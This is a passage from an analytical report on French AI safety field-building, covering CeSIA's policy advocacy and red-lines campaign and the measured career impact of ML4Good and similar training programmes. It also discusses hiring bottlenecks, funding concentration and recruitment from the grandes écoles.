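European policy has also shifted in a direction CeSIA opposes. CeSIA's newsletter *À qui profite la simplification des règles ?* ("Who benefits from simpler rules?") criticised the Commission for announcing a substantial loosening of the rules on generative AI. On 9 July 2026, CeSIA and six other European organisations sent the Commission's president an open letter asking the Commission to apply the law. Bengio and Russell also signed, as did Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament. As CeSIA's *Attachez vos ceintures* explains, the Commission can demand documents and corrections from AI companies and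 fine them up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover.

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

CeSIA's best-known project is the Global Call for AI Red Lines, an appeal to governments to agree on limits that no AI system or developer may cross. CeSIA launched it in September 2025 with The Future Society and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Twelve Nobel laureates signed it, along with more than 90 organisations and 10 or 11 former heads of state (CeSIA has given both numbers). Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa presented it at the UN General Assembly, and Bengio spoke about it at the Security Council.

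CeSIA's *From Nobel Signatures to Binding Red Lines*, a funding application from the end of 2025, describes its plan for turning signatures into rules. CeSIA wanted AI companies to agree on common danger thresholds. One of its examples was AI that speeds up AI research, where OpenAI's threshold was a fivefold speedup and Anthropic's was a twofold speedup. CeSIA also wanted a "champion state" to press for a G7 statement in June 2026 and a UN resolution in September. It considered France ideal because France held the G7 presidency that year and has a permanent seat on the Security Council.

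Some of the preparatory work went ahead. Segerie's CV lists a workshop in Delhi with officials from several governments, another at UNESCO in Paris, and a third in London, where staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other AI developers compared their thresholds. Bringing these people together and getting the subject before the UN is impressive for a team of seven.

Binding limits have been much harder to get. In May 2026, CeSIA's job advertisement *The AI industry is where banking was in 2006* still described replacing voluntary commitments with binding ones as something to build towards over the next 18 months. France has not been an obvious champion either. On 21 September 2026, leaders from more than twenty countries signed a separate appeal for stronger human oversight of the most advanced AI systems, but France did not sign, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer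 le contrôle de l'IA*.

### Reaching the public

CeSIA has advised or given interviews to nine French YouTubers. One of the resulting videos had more than 3 million views in its first month and later reached 4 million. CeSIA estimated that the first month's views represented almost 10 per cent of French YouTube users, but this assumes that each view came from a different person and that every viewer was French. Even a much smaller audience would be far larger than a seminar could reach.

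In 2026 CeSIA commissioned a survey from the polling company OpinionWay. According to CeSIA's *Seuls 8 % des Français veulent accélérer l'IA*, only 8 per cent of respondents wanted to speed up AI development in France and Europe, while 42 per cent wanted to slow it sharply or pause it. Safety, rights and ethics should guide AI according to 62 per cent, while 21 per cent chose performance and innovation. An advocacy organisation paid for the survey, so the wording may have favoured these answers, but the margins are wide.

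The poll does not show that CeSIA changed anyone's mind, since there was no earlier survey to compare it with. It is also a little awkward for CeSIA's argument, because if the French are already this wary of AI, public ignorance may not be the main thing holding back regulation. People can dislike AI without having thought about catastrophic risks, but CeSIA itself seems to have moved toward this view. In the job advertisement, it described the gap between what citizens want and what their institutions do as large and "underexploited".

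### SaferAI and the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab

Other people left EffiSciences to work on AI policy elsewhere. Siméon Campos, whom CeSIA lists as a co-founder of EffiSciences, later founded SaferAI, which works on how AI companies measure and manage risk. SaferAI is a core partner in the consortium that holds the AI Office's contract on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, according to FAR.AI's *From Discovery to Deployment*. FAR.AI, a research organisation, leads the consortium, which will supply the AI Office with threat models, benchmarks and assessments of leading AI models, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*. So people from one small French student initiative are now working on two of the six lots in the same European tender.

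The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, where Andréoletti now works, also employs former ML4Good participants, according to Segerie's CV. ML4Good lists CeSIA and SaferAI among the places where its alumni have found work.

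## Where the approaches disagree and what the evidence shows

ML4Good also lists alumni at the European Commission and the UK AI Safety Institute. It is harder to say how many would be doing the same work if they hadn't attended a camp, and much of the case for paying for camps depends on that number.

### Did the programmes change careers?

In 2023, EffiSciences measured its effect in counterfactual full-time equivalents, where one full-time equivalent is one person's full working week. Dana and colleagues counted only the AI safety work that people would do "in the coming months". In effect, they took the time each person was going to spend on AI safety, subtracted the time that person would have spent without EffiSciences, and added up the differences.

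The organisers credited the two French ML4Good camps with 7.4 equivalents. With 36 participants at about €900 each, the camps cost about €32,400, or €4,400 per equivalent. The estimate is weakest where it subtracts what participants would have done without the camp, because nobody can observe that. If half of the credited effect would have happened anyway, the cost per equivalent rises to about €8,800. The cost also depends on how long participants keep going. If they stopped after six months, a full year of extra work would cost about €8,800 on the organisers' estimate and €17,500 on the more cautious one.

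Dana and colleagues described the result as 3.7 new full-time people starting work on AI safety after each camp, which is misleading. Sixteen participants became highly involved, so even if they accounted for all 7.4 full-time equivalents, they averaged less than half a full-time post each.

EffiSciences reported 43 highly engaged people and 23 equivalents across all its programmes. These figures include the founders and volunteers, on the grounds that creating the AI unit had allowed them to work on AI safety themselves. Their work is real, but a funder can infer little from it about what the next camp would achieve. On the other hand, the total leaves out the camps that EffiSciences helped others run abroad.

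Other programmes have followed their alumni for longer. Holton and Yagudin, of the research consultancy Arb, assessed AI Safety Camp, which puts newcomers into project teams with a research mentor. The camp's organisers commissioned the assessment, which discloses that both of Arb's directors had attended the camp. Holton and Yagudin looked up the publications of 101 participants and found 21 who had first published on AI or AI safety after the camp, not counting the camp project. After excluding people who already had research experience in AI or a related field, they were left with eight whose careers the camp had plausibly changed.

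BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact* also gives figures for a course for newcomers. A 2024 alumni survey by MATS gives figures for a more advanced fellowship that pairs participants with experienced researchers.

| Programme | People covered | Active afterwards | Credited to the programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML4Good, first two camps | 36 | 16 highly involved (44%) | 7.4 full-time equivalents |
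| AI Safety Camp, three camps | 101 | 21 newly published (21%) | 8 people (8%) |
| BlueDot Impact, 2022 course | about 330 | 123 working roughly full-time (37%) | 20 people (6%) |
| MATS, first four programmes | 72 of about 157 | 78% of those who replied | no estimate |

Many alumni are active, but the two estimates of the share of people a programme actually redirected are only 6 and 8 per cent. If ML4Good's rate were also 8 per cent, its first two camps would have redirected about three people, at roughly €11,000 each. This is close to the lower end of the $12,000 to $30,000 that Holton and Yagudin estimated for AI Safety Camp. It would still be a reasonable price, since they estimated that funding an AI safety researcher costs about $80,000 a year.

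ML4Good may well have done better than 8 per cent. Holton and Yagudin counted only people who published, so they would have missed anyone who went into policy or field-building. French students in 2022 also had few other ways to discover AI safety. That advantage has probably shrunk, because ML4Good now prefers applicants who have already taken a first step into the field, and more of them would presumably have found another way in.

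Different response rates make the surveys hard to compare. Four of the 24 people who answered the AI Safety Camp survey said the camp had been pivotal in starting their alignment work. That is 17 per cent of respondents, but only 1.6 per cent of all 249 participants if nobody else felt the same way. MATS heard from 46 per cent of its alumni, so its 78 per cent figure would fall to 36 per cent if none of the others would have added to it. That is unlikely, because *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, an analysis of more than 600 alumni profiles from nine fellowships, including MATS, gives a preliminary figure of around 80 per cent still working in AI safety.

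People who stay in AI safety after a programme did not necessarily enter the field because of it. In the MATS survey, 30 per cent of respondents said they would have taken part without the stipend, which was $4,800 a month in the summer of 2023. People this determined would often have got into AI safety another way, perhaps a year later.

MATS surveyed its alumni again in 2025 and got 123 responses. Asked how the fellowship had helped them, 32 people mentioned research or technical skills, but 30 mentioned a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. This gives some support to EffiSciences' view that a programme can be useful without teaching people much. MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to reply, and treats the results as an upper bound on its impact.

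ML4Good requires participants to agree to fill in surveys after the camp. According to Jack S, its programme director, it has published an impact assessment that it had previously used only in a funding application. The assessment includes a response rate and a full cost per outcome, which is more than most such programmes publish, but it has no comparison group. ML4Good aims to follow up rejected applicants from its next cohort.

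This would be a big improvement, and ML4Good is in a good position to do it. About 20 people per camp reach the interview but don't get a place. With twelve camps a year, that makes about 240 rejected interviewees to compare with 240 participants, and public profiles would show what many of them are doing. The comparison would be less informative about the most outstanding participants, who matter most if Dana and colleagues are right that nearly all the impact comes from a very small number of people, though they are also the most likely to have succeeded without a camp.

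### A shortage of recruits or of places?

Even a camp that changes people's plans achieves little if they then have nowhere to work. Dana and colleagues described the existing routes into AI safety as "clogged". They struggled to get students to take the last step into research, mostly because many could not find a first internship or programme.

EffiSciences had one research intern and planned to offer more internships, as well as grants and research posts, in partnership with ENS Paris. CeSIA later budgeted $50,000 for research grants and internships, enough for perhaps a dozen interns at the French legal minimum if none of it went to grants. There seems to be no published count of how many interns it took, and the university laboratory that the founders hoped for does not appear to have opened. Most of the jobs that came out of EffiSciences are in the organisations its members went on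 to start, and many are policy jobs, which are little help to an MVA student who wants to write a thesis on interpretability.

Holton and Yagudin distinguish between pushing people into a field by training them and pulling them in by offering paid positions. They argue that training more researchers will not advance a field that mainly lacks money for positions. They could not tell whether AI safety was short of researchers or of money, but leaned towards training new researchers, partly because newcomers may win university, government or industry funding that would not otherwise go to the field. This argument is attractive for France, where public institutions pay for most doctorates, but it only works if someone in a French laboratory is willing to supervise AI safety research.

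AI safety employers have plenty of applicants in 2026. *New talent is coming to AI safety*, an article based on interviews with 18 experienced professionals and 7 people on the hiring side, describes single roles that drew hundreds of applications, including one that drew 670. One employer routinely found at least 20 candidates per round who seemed ready to advance. Yet positions stayed open for months. One senior candidate went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team.

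Employers had reasons to be careful. Some received CVs so closely tailored to the job that they could not be genuine, and one found that candidates with impressive operational experience did surprisingly badly in work trials. Most of the professionals had come forward after reading an earlier article on the subject, so people with bad experiences may be over-represented. Still, AI safety organisations seem to have plenty of applicants and trouble judging them.

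ML4Good claims that professionals are easier to place than students. Professionals can do a wider range of jobs, but employers may not recognise their experience, which weakens the claim. A public health worker with more than 20 years in the field commented on the article that several people had called former government employees too rigid for AI safety. Five interviewees on the hiring side described screening questions that rewarded familiarity with the community, such as having attended its events or knowing its vocabulary. An eight-day camp can supply that familiarity, which may be much of what a professional gains from it. But the field gains very little if the camp only helps one good candidate get a job over another.

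More senior people would help both groups. In a review posted on the EA Forum in May 2026, Weronika Żurek suggests that the field is short of senior mentors, experienced operators, field-builders and grant-makers. Żurek also estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish AI safety research fellowships this year. With that many people finishing, another 20 beginners matter much less than they did in 2022. In France, persuading one professor to take up the subject might be more useful, since a professor can supervise new students every year. EffiSciences held talks for senior researchers, but it has reported far more about its students.

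### One small organisation with several jobs

When CeSIA applied for funding on Manifund, Neel Nanda questioned its decision to do more than train people. Nanda commented that advocacy, research and field-building seemed very different things for such a small and new organisation to attempt at once, and asked why CeSIA had made this choice and how worried it was about spreading itself too thin.

Florent Berthet agreed that CeSIA might eventually have to narrow its work, but preferred to try several approaches first and drop the less useful ones later. After two years of teaching, the team knew how much time it took. BELLS needed only a few technical people and could stay small if money ran short. Public outreach had about half a staff member and three or four volunteers, and more than 15 volunteers helped across the organisation. CeSIA had not really begun policy advocacy and was recruiting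 someone to do it.

This was a sensible reply for a first year, as long as CeSIA was willing to drop some of its activities. It gave up the bootcamps, which went to a separate organisation, and by 2026 its small team was working almost entirely on policy. Nanda's concern therefore looks justified in the long run, though CeSIA might not have discovered what it was good at if it had specialised immediately.

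The arrangement still has drawbacks. CeSIA warned in the same application that people who knew AI safety well and had good policy contacts were hard to find. Segerie is both the director and the seminar's head teacher, so a busy year of diplomacy leaves less time for students. A school might also become uneasy if the person teaching its AI risk course is also campaigning publicly on the subject. There is no sign that ENS Ulm or ENS Paris-Saclay has objected, but the risk grows as CeSIA becomes better known.

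### Elite schools, effective altruist money and AI ethics

Recruiting in the grandes écoles also means recruiting from a narrow part of French society. Bonneau, Charousset and colleagues (2021), in *Quelle démocratisation des grandes écoles depuis le milieu des années 2000 ?*, found that 64 per cent of students in these schools came from very advantaged families, compared with 23 per cent of people their age. Their study was not about EffiSciences. EffiSciences did not choose who passes the *concours*, but a programme that teaches mainly at ENS Ulm and in the MVA will reproduce the schools' social mix.

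EffiSciences could reply that AI safety had very few places and needed exceptional mathematicians, and that the grandes écoles were where to find them. This argument is fairly strong for technical research but weaker for policy and public outreach, where it helps to understand people who did not go to a *classe préparatoire*. ML4Good has lowered some barriers by recruiting internationally and charging no fees, although participants now generally pay for their own travel.

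The influence of effective altruism is harder to assess. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) argue that ideas from effective altruism and the study of existential risk are foundational to the field. They say the field's forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions reinforce one another, so that the same community recruits people and produces the knowledge they rely on. They studied the wider AI safety community rather than EffiSciences, but parts of their description fit. EffiSciences took its curriculum from that community, sent students to the community's hackathons and published results on the community's forums.

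Recruitment beyond the grandes écoles has often gone through effective altruism circles. Most participants in the biorisk bootcamp had heard about it through effective altruism. An Indian project manager living in Germany, who wrote *Experience report ML4Good AI governance bootcamp Lyon May*, is the kind of mid-career professional that ML4Good wants. But they had read a book by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in effective altruism, and found the camp on its job board.

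Funding is also concentrated. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures give amounts for two ML4Good grants, which total £824,000 and both originated with Open Philanthropy. If Open Philanthropy stopped funding it, ML4Good would probably have to cut most of its camps. There is less evidence that funders have dictated what students learn. The biorisk seminar, for instance, kept mostly to public health. But funders can also shape a field by choosing which groups survive, and a French group that wanted to train students in a different approach to AI risk would have had far fewer places to apply for money. Other sources do exist, as some camps received Erasmus+ money.

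These ties could also hurt the field's reputation among AI ethics researchers, who were already present in French universities. EffiSciences wanted to improve relations between the two communities and have a healthier debate than it saw in other countries. In 2024 CeSIA reported "sparks" of the same division between the communities in France. It was inviting experts with different beliefs to its round tables and panels, partly to keep the debate from polarising.

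Dana and colleagues argued in 2023 that the two fields complemented each other and should do research together. But in practice they proposed that researchers learn about AI safety and adapt their own work towards it. They did not say what AI safety people would learn in return, and an ethics researcher could easily take the proposal as an invitation to switch to AI safety. Segerie's work in the MVA's course on responsible machine learning was a better start, because it put AI safety into a course that students already took for other reasons.

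The AI Act may give the two groups more to do together. Segerie's work for the AI Office concerns harmful manipulation, which can hurt people now and could be much more dangerous with more capable systems. Researchers worried about either the present harm or the future danger could use the same tests.
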